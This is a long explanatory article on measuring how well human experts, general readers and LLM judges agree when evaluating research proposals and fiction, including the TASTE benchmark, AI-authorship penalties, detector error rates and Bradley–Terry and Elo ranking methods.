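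By the same measure, agreement was 66.0 percent in an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference and 71.9 percent for papers on language models submitted to ICLR in 2024. Both are leading machine-learning conferences. Their reviewers read finished papers with results, while the reviewers of proposals had to imagine how the experiments would turn out. Si and colleagues think this is the most likely reason the reviewers of proposals agreed less.

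The 56 percent figure describes how well individual reviewers agree, since each half consisted of one or two people. It doesn't undermine the finding on novelty, because the comparison of human and machine ideas uses averages over 49 proposals, in which much of the individual error cancels out. But the same scores are a poor guide for choosing a single proposal to fund.

The team also asked several LLM judges to sort the top quarter from the bottom quarter, this time using the average of all the reviews as the standard. The best judge, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that compared ideas in pairs, scored 53.3 percent. That is lower than the human figure, but the study contained only about 130 different ideas, so the two quarters together had about 65, and the gap comes to about two ideas. The results show only that these 2024 models were close to guessing and that the human reviewers weren't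 far above it.

### Whether experts agree with themselves

Reviewers might disagree because their tastes differ or because their scores are partly random. Asking the same person to rate the same idea twice helps to separate these two causes. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, did this with 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each researcher rated seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six were AI-generated, and the seventh came from a published paper close to the researcher's field. This seventh idea returned unchanged in the second round without warning.

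The two sets of overall scores for the repeated idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 means that everyone gave the same score both times. One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale before the researchers could be 95 percent confident that the person's opinion had changed. A change from 4 to 7 is smaller than that, so it is safer to attribute it to imprecise scoring than to a change of opinion.

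Ratings on the individual criteria were no more consistent between rounds. Weighted kappa, which counts small differences less than large ones, was 0.60 for originality, 0.52 for how easy the idea would be to carry out, and 0.28 for clarity, the lowest of all the criteria.

There is much weaker evidence for the drift in the paper's title, meaning a general movement of scores in one direction. Scores for the unchanged idea rose by an average of 0.44 points, but the 95 percent interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no drift. The rise was statistically significant with some ways of removing outliers but not with others. Given how much individual scores changed, a study would need roughly 200 people to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of this size.

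Even a small drift in ratings would matter to developers who test a system, improve it and test it again. After the first round, the Duke team used the ratings to tune an LLM judge, which then picked the machine ideas for the second round. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the score for the repeated idea, which hadn't changed, rose by more. When the team subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea from their change on the machine ideas, the gain became a loss of 0.16.

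The researchers conclude that the gain was temporary, but the figures are also compatible with a real gain, because the interval around the loss runs from −0.77 to 0.45. Subtracting a person's change on a single unchanged idea removes any drift in their scoring but adds the randomness in their two scores for that idea. The advice to include an unchanged idea in every round is still good, though several would be better than one. The researchers used only one because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

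People were more consistent in how they weighed the criteria. The team estimated how much each criterion contributed to the overall score in each round and found no significant change. An expert may therefore have stable priorities but apply them inconsistently from one month to the next. Ease of carrying out the idea clearly contributed to the overall score, whereas feasibility hardly mattered in the study of prompting ideas. That may be because most of the projects in that study were easy, and this result fits that explanation.

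### Letting reviewers talk before they decide

Some disagreement comes from mistakes that a short conversation could correct. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) included such conversations in its process for collecting ratings. It tests whether a judge prefers the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. Much of it concerns risks from future systems, so there is often no result to check a proposal against.

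All the proposals came from one system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so differences between human and machine style could not affect the ratings. The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship. They had the model infer a question that might have led to each one, added some questions of their own, and kept 45 questions in total. The system then wrote three new proposals for each question.

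Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, and four of them worked on each question. Working alone, each researcher first scored the question's three proposals from 1 to 5 and stated whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each person could revise their scores afterwards.

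The two pairs never discussed the question with each other, so the team checked each researcher's preferences only against those of the other pair. Two people who have just spent an hour discussing some proposals will probably agree about them, whether or not they are right.

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and confidence filtering together raised this agreement from 53 to 68 percent.

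| Agreement with the other pair | All judgements | Strong confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 59% |
| After discussion | 49% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not increase overall agreement. Among the judgements people felt sure about, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent, but these figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. If the rise is real, talking to a colleague may mainly have helped people notice which of their opinions they should be less sure about.

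The team had a language model sort the disagreements in the recorded discussions by cause. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6 percent both found the text confusing. A conversation can fix all of these problems. It is less likely to settle the 23 percent that came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, or the 21 percent in which the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Most of the remaining cases had no clear category.

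The team turned the ratings into a test by keeping pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

Baig and colleagues estimated how often another expert would choose the same answer. Most of the pairs joined proposals written for different questions, so often no single outside researcher had scored both. The team therefore drew one score for each proposal at random from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, this matched the answer 77 percent of the time. For the 50 pairs in which an outside researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83 percent.

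### What 77 percent agreement says about accuracy

Agreement is not the same as being right, but under some assumptions one can calculate the second from the first. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that two judges each pick it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and assuming that the judges do better than chance, gives

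p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With agreement of 0.77, the square root is √0.54, or about 0.73, and p is about 0.87, so each judge would be right about 87 percent of the time. Both would then be right in about 75 percent of cases and both wrong in about 2 percent, which adds up to the 77 percent agreement.

| Two judges agree | Each is right |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |
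| 83% | 91% |

In the first line, two experts who agree only 53 percent of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, could each be picking the better proposal 62 percent of the time. Low agreement makes individual verdicts unreliable, but the experts may still be judging better than chance.

The calculation also gives a ceiling for scores on TASTE. If 87 percent of its answers are right, a judge who was always right would score 87 percent, because they would lose marks on every pair where TASTE's answer is wrong.

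None of the assumptions holds exactly. The answers come from researchers who were confident and had seen a large difference, while the comparison scores came from colleagues who may have been less sure. If the answers are right 95 percent of the time, the comparison scores need to be right only 80 percent of the time to produce the same agreement. The sampling error is also large. The pairs aren't independent, because the same proposals recur, but even if they were, a sample of 85 would put the true agreement anywhere from about 68 to 86 percent, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80 to 92 percent.

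The biggest worry is that the researchers' ratings may not be independent. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and they may share opinions about which techniques are promising. If those opinions are wrong, the researchers will agree on inaccurate ratings.

### How models did on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues gave the pairs to 19 models, in both orders and with and without the original question, and had each model estimate how likely each proposal was to be the preferred one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the answers 60 percent of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41 percent, and none of them scored clearly differently from chance. Even Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

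If a judge matches a set of answers 60 percent of the time, and those answers are 87 percent accurate, then under the same assumptions as before the judge would be right about 64 percent of the time. The uncertainty is again about ten points either way, so TASTE can't rank models that score close together.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which went from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest. It was the only model to improve with effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Seeing examples of the researchers' past preferences helped only some models. In their explanations, the models often relied on crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher had liked before.

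The models also dwelt on how well a proposal answered the original question, although the rubric told judges not to. Fable 5 matched 69 percent of the answers on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If its overall score was 60 percent, it matched only about a quarter of the answers on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs when the team removed the question. The order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

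The comparison between people, who scored 77 percent, and models, which scored 60 percent, was not a fair one. The researchers had talked to a colleague before settling on the preferences that became the answers, and the models had no such chance. Before discussion, and without filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. The team also favoured people by choosing pairs that people felt sure about, without looking for pairs that models felt sure about.

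The researchers had only 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The reviewers of prompting ideas spent about three times as long on each review. The models also reasoned only briefly, mostly producing a few thousand words or fewer per pair. So neither score shows how well the researchers or the models would judge after more thought. A grant panel with ten minutes per application would expect to make some mistakes, and would probably want someone to look up earlier work before it decided.

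### The cost of keeping only clear cases

In about 980 pairs, a researcher had strong confidence and gave the two proposals different scores. Requiring a two-point gap between the scores left 166 pairs, and the limit on repeated proposals reduced these to 92. The gap requirement raised agreement from 64 to 79 percent for proposals written for different questions, but it removed five out of six pairs.

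TASTE removed the close pairs, which are the ones people usually need help with. A funder with money for ten projects needs more help choosing between the tenth- and eleventh-best applications than telling the best from the worst. A model could do well on TASTE and still be useless for that choice.

Filtering out pairs that experts disagree on may also remove the most interesting ideas. If half the experts think a proposal is brilliant and the other half think it is hopeless, it is less likely to be included in the test. Some of these proposals will be bad ones that a few experts misjudged, but others may be unusual ideas whose value isn't yet obvious. Researchers can keep the contested pairs as a separate set, report how many there were, and show how well judges do on both sets.

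In close cases, adding reviewers helps more than stricter filtering. If each reviewer is right 62 percent of the time, as the unfiltered agreement in TASTE implies, a majority vote of three would be right about 68 percent of the time and a majority vote of nine about 78 percent, provided that the reviewers don't make the same mistakes. Si and colleagues paid $25 per review. At that rate, having nine people read both proposals would cost $450.

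## Asking readers and writers to judge stories

A story is in one way easier to judge than a research proposal, because the reader has the finished work and doesn't need to imagine how it will turn out. But deciding whose judgement should count is harder, because experts and ordinary readers often want different things from a story.

### Letting experts use their own idea of creativity

Psychologists often measure creativity without a rubric. Their most common method is the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. It treats a work as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is.

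The researcher gives every writer the same open-ended task, such as writing a story that contains certain words. The judges need experience with that kind of work, but they need not all have the same amount. They work alone, without training or a definition of creativity. Each judge reads the works in a different random order and rates them against one another, rather than against the best fiction they know. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether they distinguish creativity from good craftsmanship.

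Then the researcher checks whether the judges agreed. The ratings count as a measure of creativity only if they did, and each work's score is then the average of its ratings.

How reliable the average is depends on how many judges there are and how closely they agree. If r is the typical correlation between two judges, the reliability of the average of k judges is

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

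When the scores of ten judges typically correlate at only 0.3, their average has a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or 0.81. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, so this panel would pass easily even though any two of its members agree little. A paper should therefore report both the typical correlation between judges and the reliability of their average score.

Because the ratings are relative to the batch, a story rated 4 in a weak batch may be worse than one rated 3 in a strong batch, and scores from two studies can't be compared directly. The technique also can't show when the experts are all wrong, because it defines a creative work by their agreement. If they all favor a passing literary fashion, stories that follow it will score well.

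### When experts and the public disagree

Psychologists disagree about how much expertise the judges need. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas compared how different kinds of judges rated the same stories. They followed Amabile's technique loosely, since they gave their judges definitions and the technique does not.

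Sixty people and 60 language models wrote stories of up to five sentences, each using three given words. One set of words was "stamp", "letter" and "send", and the instructions ruled out the obvious plot about posting a letter. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and some were very small. After the researchers removed unsuitable entries, 431 stories remained.

Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience served as the experts and rated every story from 1 to 5. Ninety-six members of the public rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings for each. Three LLM judges rated all the stories. The judges didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each story, and had to guess.

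| Judges | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of machine stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts preferred the human stories, while the public preferred the machine ones by about the same margin. The human writers also scored higher on formulas for novelty, surprise and variety. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones.

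Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for features that predicted the ratings. Experts gave higher scores to stories that differed in content from others written for the same three words. Non-experts gave higher scores to stories that used a wider variety of words, and those were usually written by models. The researchers conclude that complex language can give untrained readers an illusion of creativity.

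This analysis can't show whether that is true, because it pooled the human and machine stories. Any feature that differs between the two groups will seem to predict the ratings, whatever the judges were reacting to.

The experts also read far more stories than the non-experts, 431 each compared with an average of about 14. Someone who reads "the heart of a bustling city" for the twentieth time will probably find it stale, but someone who reads it once may like it. Magazine editors see this kind of repetition, while most bookshop customers don't. Having a few non-experts read the full set of stories would show how much of the disagreement between the groups comes from training and how much from repetition.

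The experts recognised nearly all the machine stories, so the blinding had failed for them, and they may have marked those stories down partly because a machine wrote them. This bias can't explain the public's preference, because non-experts also recognised most of the machine stories and still rated the machine stories as more creative. When non-experts explained how they recognised them, they mentioned "pointless adjectives" and a lack of feeling.

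### Trained writers against fine-tuned models

Five sentences leave little room for style, and the human authors were amateurs. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) set a harder test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, most of them Master of Fine Arts (MFA) students, and asked them to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood.

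For each excerpt of up to 450 words, a writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. For each of 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works except the passages on which they had based the task.

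Readers saw one human and one machine excerpt without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to the author's style. Three of the MFA writers and about 20 college-educated readers from an online panel judged each pair. No writer judged their own work. The study collected 10,920 judgements in total.

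The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. An odds ratio normally divides one set of odds by another. With only two excerpts to choose from, the odds for the human excerpt are the inverse of the odds for the machine one, so dividing one by the other squares the ordinary odds:

odds ratio = (share choosing the machine / share choosing the human)²

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers preferred the machine's writing by a little under three to one, not eight to one. The table gives both figures. The percentages for the prompted models come from applying this formula to the published ratios.

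| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Share choosing the machine | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Experts strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from prompted models, but they preferred excerpts from fine-tuned models to the human ones. General readers favoured even the prompted models on quality. The fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so the result doesn't depend on one or two easily imitated styles.

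The experts agreed with each other much more than the general readers did. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, the experts had a kappa of 0.41 and the general readers only 0.08. After fine-tuning, the experts' kappa rose to 0.67, although they preferred the machine's excerpts by a fairly small margin. They evidently agreed that the machine's excerpt was better in some pairs and the human writer's in others. The general readers chose the machine's excerpts more often, but agreed little about which pairs they were better in.

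*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons judges wrote for their preferences. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and the effect of particular images or sentences. When 21 of the writers learned that they had preferred AI text, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

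This follow-up apparently uses the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication. It gives higher figures for the experts, who preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of cases when the models were prompted and the machine text in 62 percent after fine-tuning. The most likely reason is that these figures count the majority verdict on each pair rather than individual votes. If three judges each choose the human text 73 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will choose it about 82 percent of the time.

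The comparison was demanding, but it tested imitation. A young novelist paid $75 to sound like Ottessa Moshfegh may not produce their best work, even with unlimited time. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that the task went beyond pastiche because the writers still had to compose original prose. It did, but the writers didn't choose the plot or the voice, and those choices are much of what readers value in fiction.

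A much larger test had a similar result to the general readers' votes. More than 86,000 people took a *New York Times* quiz comparing human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI ones. With so many people, that majority is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the result still depends on which passages the newspaper chose and who decided to take the quiz.

### Whether readers can tell who wrote a story

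On 15 August 2026 the German news agency dpa (2026) ran a story headlined "People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI" about *Bot or not*, a paper by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. Marketplace also covered the paper in *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026).

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes a study of how 1,682 adults rated six short stories. People had written three, and ChatGPT had written the other three on similar themes. On average, readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher for quality and found them more engaging. The article says each adult read one story, but Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) says they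 read all six.

In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. They chose correctly about 40 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. Regular readers of fiction did no better than other people, but people with more experience of AI systems did better.

The 52 percent result fits the headline, but the 40 percent result doesn't quite. If about 450 people took part in each experiment, guessing would rarely produce a result more than five points away from 50 percent. The readers in the 40 percent experiment probably noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they assumed that the better story was the human one.

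The study has many readers but only six stories, so it is hard to say how far its result applies to other fiction. Its average precisely estimates how people react to those six, but three other stories by three other writers might have done better. In the study of five-sentence stories, non-experts guessed correctly 81 percent of the time. They were judging stories from older and often weaker models that repeated the same phrases, so the two results don't contradict each other.

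### How an AI label changes the ratings

Sears and Weisberg also told their readers who had written each story, and sometimes deliberately named the wrong author, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, regardless of who had written them. The same readers could therefore prefer ChatGPT's stories and still give any story a lower rating when it was labeled as AI-written.

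Other experiments have found the same penalty by giving identical texts different labels. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes the largest set, 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Readers rated ChatGPT's creative writing lower when they thought a machine had written it. This held for poetry and prose, for different emotional tones, and for stories about people, animals and robots. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that the team tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably reduced the penalty.

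The effect of an AI label may depend on genre. In experiments with 325 and 489 people, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that the label made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction, but not in science fiction. Perhaps readers find a machine author more fitting for science fiction, although robot characters made no such difference in the larger set of experiments.

The penalty also seems smaller in what people do than in what they say. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 people to assess a story labelled as human or AI, then measured how much money and effort they would give to finish reading it. People said they preferred the human-labelled story, but Johnson (2025) reports in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* that most would spend the same time and money on either.

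The penalty may not be a mistake. Readers make assumptions about what an author meant, and those assumptions affect what they find in the text. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they thought a famous poet had written them than when they thought a computer program had. If a story matters to someone partly because another person lived through something like it, learning that nobody did takes away one of their reasons for valuing it.

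Whether to hide the author depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. A developer who wants to know which model writes better should hide it, because a label would affect the ratings regardless of the prose. A publisher who plans to disclose AI use should test the stories with an honest label. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether readers would still prefer the fine-tuned models' writing after disclosure.

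Readers can still guess whether a machine wrote a story when the label is hidden, so researchers should ask for their guesses after the ratings, as with research proposals. If the machine stories score lower only among readers who suspected a machine, the suspicion may have lowered the scores, but some readers will suspect a machine because they found the story weak.

### What the prize disputes can show

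Literary prizes seem to offer a more natural test, because experienced judges choose among real entries without knowing that they are part of an experiment. Several disputes in 2026 concerned stories that critics suspected of being machine-written, but outsiders can't be sure whether they were.

*Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) describes two of these disputes. In May, the magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and critics accused the Caribbean winner of generating the story with AI. Pangram, an AI detector, then processed all the winning stories since 2012 and classed this one and stories by two other writers as involving at least some AI. In October, the winner of the Caine Prize for African fiction faced a similar accusation, again largely because of Pangram.

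In both cases the use of AI is an allegation, and the other evidence is thin. Kejera, whose own story was on the Commonwealth shortlist in 2020, finds the suspicion of the Caribbean winner at least plausible because that writer had publicly praised language models. But plenty of people praise a tool without using it for a particular job. In the Caine case, critics pointed to stereotypes about African life, which human authors have long written too.

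How far a detector can be trusted depends on how often it mislabels human writing as machine-written. When Chakrabarty and colleagues tried Pangram on their excerpts, it mislabeled none of the 150 human ones and caught 97 percent of the prompted machine texts. That is impressive, but the human sample was small. A detector that mislabels 2 percent of human texts would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 150 of them.

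Five regions over 15 years make about 75 winning stories. If people wrote all of them, a detector that wrongly flags 2 percent of human writing would have about a 78 percent chance of flagging at least one, and about a 19 percent chance of flagging three or more. The real error rate may be far lower, but it may be higher for these stories than for the excerpts, whose authors were all studying or working in the United States. Kejera argues that detectors are biased against writers of "non-standard" English.

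Stories that won before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 are a useful check on a detector, because almost any it flags would be false positives. But when a detector doesn't flag a suspect story, that is weak evidence that a person wrote it. Pangram flagged only 3 percent of the excerpts from fine-tuned models, so a writer who fine-tuned a model would probably escape detection.

A mistaken accusation can have serious consequences. Marketplace notes that authors have lost publishing deals or had books withdrawn after being accused, and links to the case of one who lost a $2 million deal and says he is innocent.

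If an accusation that a winning story used AI were true, it would show that experienced judges can choose a partly machine-written story over many human ones, which is more than many people expected. It wouldn't show how good such stories usually are, because nobody knows how many others the judges rejected. It also wouldn't show how much the writer contributed, because someone who generates a hundred openings, keeps one and rewrites it for a month has also used AI.

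A story's success in a contest is easier to interpret when its writers disclose how they used a computer. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award openly allowed computer-assisted entries, and in 2016 a story that a university team had written with a program passed the first round of judging. People had worked out the plot and characters in advance, so the result is some evidence of what the team and its program could do together, but little evidence of what the program could do alone.

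Some critics instead concluded from the Commonwealth dispute that the prize rewards formulaic stories that any chatbot could produce. Kejera reread all the winners since 2012 and found that they shared some traits, such as reflective characters and rather little plot, but varied too much in form to follow a formula. Kejera also points out that volunteers often do the first reading for prizes and magazines. With hundreds of stories to read, they tend to favour ones that make their point in the first two paragraphs. Winning therefore depends partly on how well a story appeals to someone reading in a hurry.

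### Choosing the readers

A study should ask the kind of readers whose opinion it is meant to predict. A literary magazine should ask editors and writers, while a company selling romance novels should ask people who buy them. The choice of readers can reverse the result, as it did for the quality of the prompted models' excerpts. Averaging the two groups' opinions would give a figure that describes neither group. The choice also affects future models, because developers use readers' votes to train them.

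General readers are cheaper than experts but agree less, so a study needs more of them. Kappa can roughly replace r in the formula for averaged ratings. With the experts' kappa of 0.41, three judges per pair give a reliability of about 0.68. With the general readers' 0.08, it takes about 24 people to reach the same level. Ismayilzada and colleagues give five non-experts per story as the usual minimum, which would reach only 0.30.

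At the rates in that study, three experts cost less than 24 general readers. An expert earned $7.50 per quality comparison, so three cost $22.50. General readers earned about $15 an hour, so 24 of them would cost about $36 if each needed six minutes to read two excerpts and explain a choice. But three experts can't replace general readers when the question is what the public likes.

### How many stories to use

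For comparing two authors or two models, the number of stories usually matters more than the number of readers per story. If different people provide all the ratings, the uncertainty in an author's average comes from two places:

variance of the average = (variance between stories / number of stories) + (variance between readers / number of ratings)

Suppose that an author's stories vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.7 points on a five-point scale, that readers' ratings of the same story vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a researcher can collect 300 ratings. The standard error of the author's average rating is 0.41 points if 100 readers rate each of three stories, but 0.09 if three readers rate each of 100 stories. With only three stories, the error stays above 0.40 however many readers rate them.

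To choose a single prize winner, judges need a precise score for each of the leading stories, so it makes sense to have many people read a short list.

### Story length and the human baseline

Readers can judge short texts quickly, but their judgments mostly reflect the quality of the sentences. A 450-word passage can show whether a writer has a voice, but not whether an ending justifies 20 pages of preparation, and five sentences show even less. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short excerpts partly because the models of the time couldn't keep a long narrative coherent, so their results don't extend to novels or even full short stories.

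One compromise is to judge only part of a longer work. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, a study of AI and collaborative writing, Asano and Bastos had 58 people with creative writing backgrounds rank endings for 25 Japanese stories. Human and machine stories should also be about the same length, for the same reason that research proposals should be.

"Human-written" stories come from very different kinds of writers. The five-sentence stories came from members of an online panel, the imitations from trained writers following someone else's plot, and the stories in the Torrance Test study from *The New Yorker*. The same model could beat the panel members and lose badly to the *New Yorker* writers. A study should report who the writers were, what they earned, how long they had and whether they were working in their own style.

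Human writers and models should also have the same chance to discard their failures. A magazine story has been redrafted by its author and selected by an editor, while most studies use the first story a model writes. To learn how good a model's typical story is, researchers should compare it with a typical human one. To learn what a writer could get from the model with some patience, they can have a person choose the best of 20 machine stories, but they should then give each human writer time to write 20 stories and discard 19.

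## Comparing works in pairs and building a ranking

Judges who give different scores may still agree on which of two works is better. Language models also seem better at comparing works than at scoring them. When Si and colleagues needed an automatic judge for research ideas, they first had models predict the review scores of real conference papers. The models did this poorly, but they did better when they only had to pick the better of two papers.

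A comparison gives no absolute score, so a story can rank first among ten dull ones and still be dull. One remedy is to include a few works of known standing, such as a published story and one that several magazines rejected, and see where the new stories rank among them. There are also many possible pairs to compare, and the choices may contradict each other.

### From wins to strengths

The obvious way to rank works is by the share of comparisons they won, but this is unfair when some of them faced harder opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each work a positive number s, its strength, and assumes that

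P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A story with a strength of 3 should beat a story with a strength of 1 three times out of four. These odds depend only on the ratio of the two strengths, so doubling every strength doesn't change them.

Suppose readers make 35 comparisons among three stories, with these results:

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
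| **Story A** | – | 6 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| **Story B** | 4 | – | 16 | 20 | 30 |
| **Story C** | 1 | 4 | – | 5 | 25 |

A and B each won two-thirds of their comparisons. But A mostly faced B, while B mostly faced C, the weakest of the three.

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make these results most likely. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a way to do this in 1929. Start with every strength at 1, then replace each one using this formula, which adds up a term for each opponent j:

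new s_i = total wins of i / sum of [comparisons between i and j / (s_i + s_j)]

In the first round, A gets 10 / (10/2 + 5/2) = 1.33, B gets 20 / (10/2 + 20/2) = 1.33, and C gets 5 / (5/2 + 20/2) = 0.40. Dividing all three by C's strength keeps C at 1 and makes the rounds easier to compare. Each later round repeats the calculation with the new strengths until they stop changing.

| Round | A | B | C |
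|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 3.77 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.73 | 3.78 | 1 |
| Final | 5.21 | 3.77 | 1 |

The first round reflects only the win rates, so A and B are tied. From the second round on, A moves ahead because its opponents were stronger. With the final strengths, A should beat B 58 percent of the time and C 84 percent of the time. Over A's 15 comparisons, that gives 10 × 0.58 + 5 × 0.84 = 10 expected wins, which matches the number A actually won.

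A's lead is still very uncertain. A rough 95 percent interval for its chance of beating B runs from 31 to 81 percent, so a ranking without intervals can easily mislead readers.

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) rearranges Zermelo's formula so that it reaches the same answer sooner. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players, it took about 12 iterations instead of 1,270. The method breaks if a story wins every comparison, because no finite strength is high enough for it. Newman fixes this by giving every story two imaginary comparisons with an average opponent, one won and one lost.

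### Elo ratings and ties

Many leaderboards report Elo ratings, which come from chess. An Elo rating can be calculated from a Bradley–Terry strength:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If the constant is 1,000, the ratings are 1,000 for C, 1,230 for B and 1,287 for A. The constant is arbitrary, so a rating of 1,287 doesn't mean A is any good.

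The original Elo system adjusts the ratings after every result:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the chance of winning implied by the current ratings, and K sets the size of the adjustment. Because the ratings are updated after each result, the final ratings depend on the order of the results. If two stories start with equal ratings, K is 32 and each beats the other once, the story that wins the second comparison finishes about 3 points ahead. *am-ELO* (2025) criticises this order dependence when the things being rated don't change. A chess player may improve, so recent games deserve more weight, but a story stays the same between votes. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once avoids the problem.

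The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. Newman also describes a more elaborate model that estimates how common ties are and makes them most likely between equally strong opponents.

Both methods treat a tie as evidence that two competitors are about equally good, which may be wrong. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Between 30 and 40 percent of the votes were ties. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes 0.5 to 3 percent more accurate in relative terms. Ties were 37 percent more likely on the questions that GPT-4.1 had rated easiest, but were almost unrelated to how close the two models' ratings were. Many ties apparently occurred because the question was too easy to separate the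 models.

The most subjective requests produced fewer ties. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because people have stronger opinions about creative work. But a tie between two stories can mean that both were excellent, that both were bad or that the reader skimmed them, and evaluators would need to ask one more question to find out which.

### When preferences form a circle

The Bradley–Terry model puts all the works on a single scale, but preferences don't always fit on one. Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each reader is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model would give all three stories the same strength, and the ranking wouldn't show that the readers had strong and opposite opinions.

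A single LLM judge can also have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older models compare, in pairs, three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular in about 4 percent of cases when the chatbots clearly differed in quality, and in 8 percent when they were similar. For GPT-3.5 the figure was 21 to 23 percent, not much better than choosing at random, which would produce a circle 25 percent of the time because two of the eight possible sets of results are circular. Letting the judges declare ties made circles more common.

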